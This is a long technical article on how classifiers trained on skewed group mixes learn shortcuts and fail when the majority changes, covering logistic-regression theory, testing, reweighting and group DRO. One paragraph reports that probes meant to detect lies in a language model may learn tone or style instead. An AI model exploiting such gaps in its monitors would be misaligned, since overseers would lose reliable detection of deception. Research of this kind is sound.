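The failure is larger in the second case, even though τ is smaller. The ratio τm₂/m₁ is 1.06, compared with 0.39 in the first case, and the most accurate rule is right only 47.9% of the time in group B. Relying on the shortcut raises accuracy by 7.6 points in training and lowers it by 31 points after the swap.

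Logistic regression minimises log loss instead of counting errors, so its weights differ slightly from those of the most accurate rule. Both values of τ have the same form:

τ = (p × a − (1 − p) × b) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

When the model maximizes accuracy, a and b measure how densely each group's examples are concentrated near the cut-off. When it minimizes log loss, they are the average probabilities it gives to the wrong label in A and in B. Log loss therefore also counts examples far on the wrong side of the cut-off, which are more common in B. In both cases, minimizing log loss puts slightly less weight on the shortcut than maximizing accuracy does. The difference after the swap amounts to less than one point in the first case and about four in the second.

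With less regular data, the two criteria can favour very different rules. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) proves that, for log loss and any similar convex loss, a linear rule can classify some datasets almost perfectly while the loss-minimising rule gets nearly every point wrong. In the proof's example, almost all points lie very close to the cut-off and a few lie far away on the wrong side. The close points have little effect on the loss whichever way they are classified, so the distant points determine the direction of the loss-minimising rule. A small group with extreme values can therefore affect the fitted rule more than a large group does, and anyone using the normal model should first plot the features within each group to check for such values.

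### Changing the majority's share

Solving the same equation for other training shares shows how fast the failure grows. In each row below, the two groups swap shares between training and deployment.

| A's share of training | m₁ = 2, m₂ = 2: training | After the swap | m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4: training | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 70% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 79.0% |
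| 90% | 94.9% | 80.5% | 91.7% | 52.8% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 56.2% | 97.8% | 11.3% |

With continuous features, accuracy declines gradually rather than collapsing at a threshold as it did in the two-valued example, because a small change in the weights changes the predictions for only a few cases near the cut-off. Training accuracy rises throughout, even as the model becomes more fragile.

There is still one share worth calculating, the one at which accuracy in B reaches 50%. Putting τ = m₁/m₂ into the condition gives:

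p / (1 − p) = (m₂ + m₁)/(m₂ − m₁) × exp( 2m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) )

With separabilities of 1 and 4, the share is 89.2%. If the shortcut is no more separable than the stable feature, no mixture of the two groups takes B below 50%.

Because most of the damage happens when the training share is close to 100%, the first few minority examples help the most. Wang and Wang prove a limit on how much accuracy can change with the training share, and this limit grows without bound as the share approaches 0 or 1. They also tested the predicted curve on real images, including two tasks where linear models had to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and tops from trousers. Each image was joined to a second image that served as the shortcut. They estimated m₁ and m₂ from the models' accuracy at training shares of 90% and 99.9%, then predicted accuracy at other shares down to 50%. The predictions stayed close to the average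 of ten runs. This is encouraging for anyone who can train at two different shares, but the test data contained both groups equally, so the experiment checks the curve for a balanced population and not for a full flip.

### Changing the noise

Measuring the stable feature more precisely can help as much as collecting a more balanced training set. Suppose a clinic in the second case measures the stable feature twice and averages the results. If the errors are independent, the noise variance halves and m₁ rises from 1 to 2. With A still at 90% of the training data, the most accurate rule's accuracy rises from 91.7% to 95.4% in training and from 52.8% to 78.0% after the swap. If the clinic instead kept the single measurement and collected enough data from B to bring A down to 70% of the training data, accuracy on the same deployment population would be 75.7%.

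Wang and Wang simulated an extreme case in which group A made up 99.9% of the training data and the groups were equal in size in the test data. Test accuracy was 52.8% when separability was 2 for the stable feature and 5 for the shortcut, 82.7% when it was 5 for both, and 97.0% when it was 5 for the stable feature and 2 for the shortcut. The equations above give 57%, 83% and 94%. The differences may arise because a finite training sample with so large a majority contains very few minority examples.

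Blurring the shortcut is less reliable than sharpening the stable feature. Sharpening the stable feature, which raises m₁, reduces dependence on the shortcut wherever the best τ is unique. Wang and Wang can guarantee the same for blurring the shortcut, which lowers m₂, only while m₂ is at most 2(√(m₁ + 1) + 2), or about 6.8 for m₁ = 1.

A model's builders may also change separability unintentionally. Adversarial training, for example, adds small, misleading disturbances to the training inputs so that the model learns to resist them. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied its effect in the same normal model. When the training data were moderately skewed, one common type of disturbance reduced reliance on the shortcut. In highly skewed data, it did so only if the stable feature was easier to separate than the shortcut.

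### How much imbalance does no harm

Pan and colleagues used the model to ask whether training data must be balanced. They set both separabilities to 2 and calculated accuracy for 117,649 (49³) training mixes, which varied in the proportion of each label and in how often the shortcut matched each label. Balanced training data gave an accuracy of 0.921 on a test population with all four combinations of label and shortcut in equal numbers. The best tenth of the mixes scored at least 0.918, and many of them were far from balanced.

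In the symmetric version, A's share of training can rise to about 65% before accuracy on the balanced test falls below 91.8%. When A's share is 90%, accuracy is 87.7%. Moderate imbalance is therefore acceptable on this test, but a very large majority is not. The balanced test also understates the harm from a flip. A model trained with A at 65% scores 90.1% when B makes up 90% of deployment, about two points below the stable feature alone.

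Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks on 343 mixes of each of four datasets, three of images and one of text, and again found unbalanced mixes that matched the balanced one. They also used the theoretical model to choose which group to collect more data from, and this improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance. They tested this from three starting mixes, picked because the theory predicted a large advantage there.

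The result assumes that the stable attribute always agrees with the label, so all errors come from noise in its measurement. It also assumes that this noise is normal and equally large in every group, and that training has unlimited data and finds the most accurate linear rule. If B's measurements are noisier, for instance because its hospital has older equipment, the two accuracy formulas need a separate σ for each group and the simple condition for τ no longer applies.

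### Stopping before the end

All of these figures are for a fully trained model. Gradient descent, the basic training method for neural networks, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the weights start at zero and both features have noise of standard deviation 1, the relative weight after the first step is τ = 2p − 1. With A at 90%, this is 0.8, much higher than the final value in either case.

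| Stage of training | m₁ = 2, m₂ = 2: training | After the swap | m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4: training | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 93.8% | 62.6% | 90.0% | 20.8% |
| At the lowest log loss | 94.9% | 81.2% | 91.7% | 56.6% |

In both cases, the rest of training raises accuracy by less than two points on the training data, but by 19 and 36 points after the swap. Someone who stops when training accuracy levels off would miss most of this improvement. A strong ridge penalty has a similar effect to stopping early, as in the two-valued examples.

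The first step also depends on the shortcut's units of measurement. Multiplying every value of the shortcut by 2 doubles both μ₂ and σ₂, which leaves its separability unchanged, along with the finished model's predictions if there is no penalty. But the first step now gives τ = 3.2. With separabilities of 2, accuracy at that point is 88.3% in training and 25.5% after the swap. Rescaling each feature to an overall variance of 1 removes this dependence on units. In the case with the easier shortcut, it also lowers the first step's τ from 0.8 to 0.32, because the distance between the two labels' averages accounts for more of the shortcut's variance. This raises accuracy after the swap from 20.8% to 46.3%.

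Bachoc and colleagues explain why gradient descent fits the majority first in more general models. When the minority's part of the loss is small, almost everywhere a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. The exceptions are small regions around the solutions that suit the majority alone. Gradient descent can therefore get most of the way to such a solution before the minority visibly affects its path. The short remaining distance takes a long time because the loss is nearly flat there.

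They also measured the delay in image tasks. In the task with a 3% minority described earlier, a model with ordinary random starting weights reached 99% overall training accuracy after 100 passes through the data and 99% accuracy on the minority after 140. Starting from weights chosen to lead straight to a majority-only solution, it took 600 passes. Those weights were deliberately bad, so 40% extra training is more typical for this task.

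In another experiment they removed most of the images of one class from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 90% accuracy on the reduced class much later than it did overall:

| Reduced class's share of training | Extra training for 90% accuracy | Extra training for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 292% | 61% |
| 1.1% | 164% | 49% |
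| 3.2% | 113% | 31% |
| 8.2% | 0% | 0% |

Larger networks needed less extra training, but ResNet-101 still needed 145% more at the smallest share. For bluish satellite images, which made up about 3% of another dataset, the extra training was only 45%, so the minority's share doesn't determine the delay by itself. As with the high-income women in the census data, a rare label may account for part of the delay in CIFAR-10.

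In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10, and tracked the order in which it learned to tell them apart. It could distinguish the common digits from each other by step 40 and common from rare ones by step 150, but it didn't separate the two rare digits until step 183. They also prove, in a simplified model, that the time needed to learn a distinction among rare classes, relative to one among common classes, grows with the square root of the imbalance, so with a tenfold imbalance the rare distinction should take about three times as long.

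The choice of training method affects the delay. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) gives upper limits on how long each method can go on favouring the majority whatever the minority looks like. If the minority's influence on the loss falls to a tenth, the limit grows a hundredfold for gradient descent and tenfold for sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and resembles the Adam family. The limit grows only logarithmically for Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. In a test on forest data, a hidden minority of aspen made up 1.6% of the examples. Early in training, accuracy on the aspen was 64% with AdamW, a member of the Adam family, and 51% with plain stochastic gradient descent. Accuracy on the majority differed by less than three points between the two methods.

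Many standard routines fit logistic regression with Newton's method or an approximation to it, so slow learning is mainly a concern with stochastic gradient descent, which people often use for very large datasets. But training to completion removes only the extra reliance on the shortcut that comes from stopping early. With separabilities of 1 and 4, the fully trained model is still 27 percentage points less accurate after the swap than a model that uses only the stable feature.

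### When the two features always agree

If all the training data come from A, the stable feature and the shortcut indicate the same label in every case, apart from noise. The condition then gives τ = 1, and accuracy in B is Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(m₁ + m₂)), which is below 50% exactly when the shortcut is more separable than the stable feature. For example, accuracy is 9% when m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4.

Recent experiments on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, tested which of two features a classifier learns when they always occur together in its training text. For example, researchers trained a classifier on passages that were either Spanish code or English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it had learned the language or the type of text. They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features.

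A single strength score for each feature predicted most of the results. The researchers fitted the scores without one pair, then predicted that pair's winner. They were right for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% when they retrained the whole model. Probes are linear classifiers trained on the language model's internal activations. For probes, a feature's strength closely followed the distance between its two average activations. The normal model gives the same result when the penalty is strong, because the weights are then proportional to the distances between averages and the noise matters less. This explanation doesn't apply to retraining the whole model, where the distances predicted strength much less well.

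Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A probe meant to detect lies could therefore learn tone or style instead, if the lies in its training data also differ from the honest passages in those ways. The individual results are less reliable than the ranking of features, because an AI system carried out most of the experiments and the researchers didn't review its code in detail.

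One finding contradicts the normal model, in which only a group's share of the training data matters. When the researchers added passages in which the two features conflicted, how much the classifier changed depended on the number of those passages, not their share. The normal model assumes unlimited data and overlapping labels, but a probe with thousands of activations as inputs may be able to fit every training passage. The groups' shares can then lose their influence on the final weights.

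## Testing a trained model before the majority changes

The forecasts so far started from known match rates or separabilities. Nobody knows these exactly for a real model, but a tester can make the same forecasts using labelled test cases from each group. The tester chooses groups whose shares might change, measures accuracy and log loss in each, and calculates both for every possible mix of the groups.

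Good groups to test are those that could grow or shrink after launch, such as hospitals, regions, age bands, types of scanner or customers from a new sales channel. The test data must record the group and be separate from the training data. Dividing the same data in several ways is useful because comparing hospitals can miss a gap between younger and older patients that exists in every hospital.

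### Accuracy at every possible mix

Overall accuracy is the average of acc(A) and acc(B), weighted by the groups' shares. For a fixed model, its plot against A's share in deployment is therefore a straight line from acc(B) at 0% to acc(A) at 100%. Log loss also follows a straight line. These are the values for the ordinary models in the two small examples:

| A's share of deployment | Separate-features: accuracy | Separate-features: log loss | Reversing-feature: accuracy | Reversing-feature: log loss |
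|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.34 | 95% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.40 | 86% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 54% | 0.88 | 14% | 1.22 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.94 | 5% | 1.33 |

The usual test averages accuracy over held-out data with the training mix, and both models score 86% on it. The average doesn't show how differently they perform after the swap, because B makes up only a tenth of the test cases. Raising acc(B) from 0% to 100% would raise the average by only ten points.

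The line also shows the share below which a model becomes unacceptable. If a clinic needs 75% accuracy, the separate-features model fails once A's share drops below 62.5%, and the reversing-feature model fails below 78%. A model's probabilities can become useless while most of its classifications are still correct. In the separate-features example, log loss is worse than always predicting 50% once A's share drops below 41%, although accuracy at that share is still about 67%. Log loss therefore needs its own line. The accuracy line can also be flat while the log loss line is steep, as in the reversing-feature example with A at 82% of training.

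Kim and colleagues show that with more groups, the change in overall loss is the sum of each group's change in share times its loss. Suppose a model has log losses of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 at three hospitals, and the hospitals' shares move from 70%, 20% and 10% to 20%, 30% and 50%. The overall log loss rises by −0.5 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.215, from 0.38 to about 0.60.

### Why overall accuracy is a poor guide

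In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022), Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe describe a simulation in which overall accuracy rises while accuracy in the minority falls. They trained logistic regression on 10,000 points from two groups, A and B, with two normally distributed features. A point's label was "yes" if the sum of its features was above its own group's average. B's features were lower on average than A's, so one straight line could perfectly classify either group alone but not both together. They varied only the groups' shares of the data. The last column below applies the formula for a swap to their results.

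| A's share of training | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79.7% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 90.7% | 65.2% | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 59.2% | 94.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who saw only the overall figures would choose the model in the last row, which does worst after a swap.

Accuracy in B also understates the problem. The pooled model's cut-off lies between the two groups' own cut-offs, so the model classifies B's "no" cases correctly but misses many of its "yes" cases. Half of B's cases are "no", so at 59.2% accuracy the model finds only about 18% of the "yes" cases. The tester should therefore measure accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" cases in each group.

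In a version with ten features, group A made up 80% of the data, and people changed some of their features in response to each new model. After 30 rounds of retraining on fresh data with the same group shares, accuracy was about 90% in group A and 54% in group B.

A model with better overall accuracy isn't necessarily better for the minority. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the nonlinear correlation of ML performance between data subpopulations*, tested this on six image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 500 neural networks with different designs, learning rates, batch sizes and training times. When they plotted accuracy in the majority against accuracy in the minority, the networks fell close to a single curve. The curve compares many models trained on the same group shares, while the straight line above describes one model as the shares change, so the two results are consistent.

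Three of the datasets contained a shortcut. In one, for example, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. On these datasets, part of the curve sloped downwards, so models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. The other three datasets had a rare minority but no obvious shortcut, and models that did better overall also tended to do better on the minority. Liang and colleagues recommend making this plot before choosing among models.

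They also showed that the curve bent more as the link between the label and the type of picture grew stronger, even when group sizes stayed the same. They kept 6,000 pictures of vehicles and 4,000 of animals, with equal numbers of each label, and changed only the strength of that link.

In their simulation with logistic regression, the curve appeared among partly trained models but disappeared once training finished, because accuracy reached 100% in both groups. That can happen only if the stable features are enough by themselves, which isn't true in either of the small examples here.

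### How many minority cases the test needs

The standard error of a group's measured accuracy is:

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases)

The usual 95% margin is about twice this figure. For a group of 100 cases with a true accuracy of 50%, the margin is roughly ten points either way, so its measured accuracy could easily be 42% or 58%.

Suppose a tester checks the separate-features model on 1,000 cases, 900 from A and 100 from B. The accuracy forecast has a margin of error of about two points at the training mix but nine points after the swap, because the forecast then depends mostly on the 100 cases from B. With 500 cases from each group, the margin after the swap would be about four points, and the margin at the training mix would rise only slightly, to 2.4 points. A test set should therefore include a larger share of the minority than the training mix does. Measuring B's accuracy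 to within five points takes nearly 400 cases from B, and measuring it to within three takes about 1,100.

When a tester checks many groups, a group can also score low by chance. If a model is 80% accurate in each of 20 groups and the tester has 100 cases from each, the lowest score will typically be about 72% or 73%. A tester who finds a low-scoring group this way should measure it again on new cases.

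Small groups are a problem in published tests too. Kim and colleagues compared many methods on five public data tables about people, online shopping and taxi rides. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, had an average accuracy of 73% across groups but only 46% in the worst group. The shopping test set had 1,233 sessions, about 185 of which ended in a purchase. Kim and colleagues split these purchases in two by a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether the session was on a weekend, so the smaller group had at most about 92 cases.

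They also defined each group by both an attribute and a label. When the evidence for either label is weak, a model usually predicts the more common one, which lowers its accuracy in any group where every example has the rarer label. Some of the gap between 73% and 46% could therefore exist even if the model used no shortcut.

### Comparing the pooled model with a fit to each group

The share sweep measures how much a flip would cost, but it doesn't reveal whether different weights would help. To find out, the tester can fit the same kind of model to each group alone. In the two small examples, this gives:

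| Training data | Separate-features: x₁ | Separate-features: x₂ | Reversing-feature: stable feature | Reversing-feature: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.857 | 0.340 | 1.386 | 1.815 |
| A only | 2.197 | 0 | 1.386 | 2.944 |
| B only | 0 | 2.197 | 1.386 | −2.944 |

In the reversing-feature example, the stable feature keeps the same weight in all three fits, while the shortcut's weight changes sign. Real data are rarely this clear, and weights can differ for reasons that have little to do with a flip:

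- With 100 training examples from B, each weight in the separate-features example has a standard error of about 0.33, so the estimates can easily be off by 0.6.
- If B's labels are noisier, all its weights may be smaller in the same proportion. This lowers the model's confidence but leaves its yes-or-no answers unchanged.
- If two features are nearly identical, the weight can move from one to the other with almost no effect on the predictions.
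- Using the same value of scikit-learn's setting C for 900 examples from A and 100 from B makes the penalty nine times as strong for B, relative to the average loss. To keep the penalty equal, C must be nine times as large for B.

Two models can also have the same weights and still differ. In Peet-Pare and colleagues' simulation, both groups need the same weights but different values of the constant b. Adding the group as a feature would solve the problem there, but it doesn't help in the separate-features example.

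Comparing the models' predictions is therefore better than comparing their weights. The tester can try each model on new cases from both groups. In the separate-features example, the pooled model is 50% accurate in B and the B-only model is 90% accurate, so using the pooled weights lowers accuracy in B by 40 percentage points. If the B-only model does no better, the pooled model may already suit B, or B may have too few training examples for a good fit. To check whether B has too few, the tester can train on increasing numbers of B examples and see whether accuracy is still rising when all of them are used.

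It also helps to know where models fitted to the training and deployment populations disagree. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied a model trained on Californian census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico. They fitted one model to each place, giving more weight to the kinds of people found in both, and used a small decision tree to find where the predictions differed most. The differences were largest for college-educated people in fields such as business and education.

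Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered in these jobs. When they added a measure of English proficiency to the data, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. So a large disagreement between group models may mean the data lack an important feature. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference for South Dakota, so one missing feature won't explain every gap.

Even when the B-only model is much better, one model might still serve both groups reasonably well, as a model based on the stable feature does in the reversing-feature example.

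### When a flip does no harm

A flip lowers accuracy only if the model does worse in B than in A, and raises it if the model does better in B. Some common datasets seem to carry little risk from a change of majority. Liu and colleagues examined five datasets that researchers often use to study fairness, including census records and data on criminal reoffending. They trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group in each and tested it on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. They measured relative regret, the percentage by which the model's error rate exceeded that of the best model for the test group. If the error rates were 22% and 20%, the relative regret would be 10%. It was small in all five datasets, which suggests that the features had much the same relation to the label in both groups. This is strong evidence that a change of majority doesn't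 always do serious damage, because the training data contained nobody from the test group.

The result doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, since even the best model may do badly on a group that is hard to predict. It is also less reassuring for logistic regression than for XGBoost, which can fit curved relationships. Suppose the risk of a disease rises with age until 60 and then levels off. XGBoost can learn the whole curve, but logistic regression fits a straight-line score, and the best line is steeper for a mostly younger group than for a mostly older one, even though risk depends on age in the same way in both.

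Changes in location were more damaging. Liu and colleagues studied 169 pairs of training and test populations in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Most pairs compared different states or cities. In at least 80% of the pairs, most of the fall came from a change in the relationship between the features and the label.

They also created a majority flip with census records from California. About 80% of the people in the training data were 25 or younger, and about 80% of those in the test data were older. XGBoost's accuracy fell by 11.2 points. A method for separating the causes of the drop attributed none of it to a change in how the features related to income. The formula for a swap implies that accuracy differed by about 19 points between the two age groups. Liu and colleagues see the drop as a sign that existing methods still handle changes in the mix of people poorly, but some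 of it may be unavoidable. Few people in the younger group earn more than $50,000, so predicting "no" is usually right for them, while older people's incomes are probably harder to predict.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect unequal accuracy even when each group has the best possible model. For example, suppose that in both groups the best prediction is right for 95% of patients with clear test readings and 60% of those with borderline readings. If 80% of patients in group A and 30% in group B have clear readings, accuracy is 88% in A and 70.5% in B.

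Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking this by weighting each test case by the estimated probability that someone with those features belongs to B. The weighted test set then has the same mix of features as B. In the example, the model's accuracy on the weighted set is 70.5%, the same as its accuracy on B, so the mix of readings explains the whole gap. If the two accuracies were clearly different, the relationship between readings and outcomes would probably be different in B. This interpretation assumes that the model doesn't use the group as an input.

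A poor model can pass this check, because the features may explain its errors equally well in both groups, so the check cannot replace the comparison with a B-only model. It also reveals little when the features almost identify the group, because few cases from the two groups are then similar enough to compare.

A gap can also come from how common each label is. Suppose "yes" cases have the same features in both groups, and so do "no" cases. Liang and colleagues' theory then implies a simple rule:

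accuracy gap = difference in the share of "yes" cases × difference between accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases

If 30% of group A's cases and 60% of group B's are "yes", and a model is right about 70% of "yes" cases and 95% of "no" cases in both groups, its accuracy is 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 points lower on B than on A. A cut-off that makes the model equally accurate on both labels would remove this gap, though it might lower overall accuracy on the training mix of groups.

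Pfohl and colleagues tried their checks on two census tasks, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. When they predicted who had public health insurance, adding the group as an input improved the predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other features generally didn't explain the gaps in performance. When they predicted income, the improvements were smaller and the other features explained more of the gaps. The income model's probabilities matched actual outcomes less well for people in the "Other" category than for the rest of the population. Adding the group as an input didn't fix this, but fitting a separate model reduced the mismatch. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have fitted this group poorly because the data included relatively few people from it.

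## Retraining when the groups are labelled

If the tests show that a pooled model does much worse in group B than a model fitted to B alone, and the training data record the group of every example, there are three standard ways to retrain the pooled model. Reweighting counts examples from some groups more heavily than others. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) repeatedly shifts weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. All three use the group labels only during training, so the finished model can make predictions for people whose group is unknown. These methods may have no effect on a model that can fit every training data point, but no linear model can do that in either of the two small examples.

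### Reweighting and subsampling

To reweight, the builders first choose the share of the training loss that each group should have. They then multiply the loss of every example by:

weight = chosen share of its group / actual share of its group

With 900 training examples from A and 100 from B, giving each group half the total weight requires a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for each A example and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each B example. The rest of training stays the same, and most software accepts these weights. The weights should add up to the number of examples, as they do here, so that any penalty on the model keeps its usual strength.

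Subsampling reaches the same balance by keeping all 100 examples from B and a random 100 from A. With plentiful data, both methods lead to the same model. The four-cell formulas give its weights:

| Example and training | Weights | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Log loss in A | Log loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate-features, ordinary | 1.857 and 0.340 | 90% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Separate-features, balanced | 1.099 and 1.099 | 70% | 70% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
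| Reversing-feature, ordinary | 1.386 and 1.815 | 95% | 5% | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| Reversing-feature, balanced | 1.386 and 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Balancing the groups works well in the reversing-feature example. When both groups count equally in training, their opposite effects on the shortcut's weight cancel, so the model uses only the stable feature. Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points for group A and rises by 75 for group B.

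In the separate-features example, A loses 20 points and B gains 20. The "only x₁" and "only x₂" cells each hold 25% of the weighted data, so the model gives the two features equal weight. When the features disagree, the score is zero, and the 70% accuracy comes from breaking these ties at random. A model fitted to a real sample won't produce exact ties. Depending on small chance differences, when the features disagree it will always follow x₁, always follow x₂, or predict the same class every time. One group could therefore end up with 90% accuracy and the other with 50%, and a second sample could reverse the two.

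### Known and unknown future shares

If the builders know the future shares, they should reweight to those shares instead of to equal ones, because the training loss then estimates the average loss in deployment. Suppose B is expected to make up 90% of cases. In the reversing-feature example, reweighting to that mix gives the shortcut a weight of −1.815, so the model predicts the opposite of what the shortcut indicates. Its accuracy is 86% if the swap happens and 14% if it doesn't. In the separate-features example, the two figures are 86% and 54%. Balanced weights give 80% accuracy in the first example and 70% in the second, whatever the shares turn out to be.

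Asiaee and Aryan likewise reweight when a census or a policy fixes the future group shares, and they consider group DRO appropriate when those shares are uncertain.

Sometimes the builders know only a range for B's share of future cases, such as 30% to 60%. A model's average loss changes linearly with that share, so it is always highest at one end of the range. The builders can therefore run group DRO on the two extreme mixes instead of on the two groups.

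### How group DRO works

Group DRO looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. This also protects against every possible mix of the groups, because the worst mix for any model consists entirely of its worst group. Training alternates between two sets of weights, those of the groups and those of the features:

1. Give every group an equal weight and set the model's weights to zero.
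2. Measure the average loss in each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × its loss), then divide by the total so that the group weights add up to one.
4. Keep the group weights fixed and move the model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the losses settle.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, which introduced this algorithm, uses a version that draws one group and one example from it at each step. It proves that, for convex losses such as log loss, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps if the final model uses the average of the weights across those steps. An earlier method trained only on the group with the worst average loss at each step and was sometimes unstable.

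In both small examples, group DRO produces the balanced model, because equal group weights already give A and B the same log loss and no change to the model would lower both losses.

With a convex loss, there is always some fixed set of group weights that leads to the same model as group DRO. Finding it is the hard part, and equal weights are only a guess. The same paper compared the two methods on neural networks, using Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may contradict the other. These are the accuracies in the worst group:

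| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, equal weights overemphasised the rarest group. The network fitted that group extremely well during training, at the expense of the others.

Training loss can also be misleading for a small group, because a model often fits the group's few training examples better than it predicts new ones. In one Waterbirds experiment, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. A common adjustment adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the builders choose. This makes group DRO give more weight to small groups, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

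The adjustment can also make the model favour the smaller group. Kim and colleagues set C to 5. With 900 examples in A and 100 in B, this would add 0.17 to A's loss and 0.50 to B's. In the reversing-feature example, the shortcut's weight then settles at about −0.6 and accuracy stays at 80% in both groups. In the separate-features example, the model follows x₂ whenever the features disagree, so accuracy is 90% in B and 50% in A.

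The step size also needs care. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes how large steps on a small dataset can move all the weight onto a single hard group. One of the paper's groups, women with a particular lung cancer, had only five training scans. Its remedy is a penalty that pulls the group weights back towards equality.

### When one group is harder to predict

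Group DRO and balancing produce different models when one group has a higher loss than the other under any model. Suppose that in the separate-features example, x₂ matches the label in B only 70% of the time instead of 90%. The best model for B then has a log loss of 0.61, while the best model for A has 0.33.

Equal group weights give x₁ a weight of 0.896 and x₂ a weight of 0.490. The log loss is 0.46 in A and 0.72 in B, so group DRO moves weight to B. With a step size of 1, and refitting the model completely in each round to keep the arithmetic simple, B's weight rises from 50% to 56%, 61%, 65% and 68%. Once it passes two thirds, the model follows x₂ instead of x₁ in every disagreement. Group DRO continues until B has about 81% of the weight and both groups have the same log loss:

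| Training | B's weight | Log loss in A | Log loss in B | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.33 | 1.03 | 90% | 50% |
| Equal group weights | 50% | 0.46 | 0.72 | 90% | 50% |
| Group DRO | 81% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 50% | 70% |

Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, as intended, but A's accuracy falls by 40 points while B's rises by 20, and the worst group's accuracy is still 50%. Both groups now have a log loss only slightly below the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. If A makes up 90% of deployment, overall accuracy is 52%, compared with 86% for ordinary training. Group DRO is more accurate overall only if A's share falls below one third. After a full swap, its accuracy is 68%, compared with 54% for ordinary training.

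Stopping at two thirds would have been better for the worst group, because the features then tie and breaking ties at random gives 70% accuracy in A and 60% in B. Anyone using group DRO should therefore check accuracy in each group as well as loss.

Noisy labels cause the same problem. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, trained a linear classifier on three groups that all followed the same rule. Two groups had 450 examples each, one of them with 20% of its labels flipped, and the third had 100. No linear model could fit the flipped labels, so the group containing them always had the highest loss. Group DRO therefore trained only on that group and not on the small one, whose labels were clean. The fitted weights varied widely from run to run.

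Piratla and colleagues also compared group DRO with ordinary training in five tests from the *WILDS* benchmarks:

| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, same groups as in training | worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| PovertyMap, same groups as in training | worst-region correlation | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PovertyMap, new groups | worst-region correlation | 0.45 | 0.39 |
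| FMoW, new groups | worst-region accuracy | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Camelyon17, new groups | average accuracy | 70.3% | 68.4% |

Group DRO did worse in four of the five tests, but this is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Three of those four tests used data from outside the training groups, which group DRO isn't meant to handle, and three of the four differences were no larger than the standard deviation between runs. In the two tests where only the groups' shares changed, group DRO did better by 14 points in one and slightly worse in the other. The simulation with noisy labels is stronger evidence against group DRO because it shows why the method fails.

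Piratla and colleagues propose training at each step on the group whose examples would most reduce the average loss over all groups. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy by about four points over group DRO. Their proof covers the equally weighted average of the group losses. In logistic regression, only one model minimizes that average, so their method, if trained to convergence, should reach the same model as equal group weights. They measured their advantage on neural networks, where the final model depends more on the path training takes.

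Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, modify group DRO by subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss a model could achieve for that group, then minimising the largest remaining excess. In the example above, this gives B 47% of the weight, close to plain balancing. Accuracy is again 90% in A and 50% in B, so the method helps A but not B.

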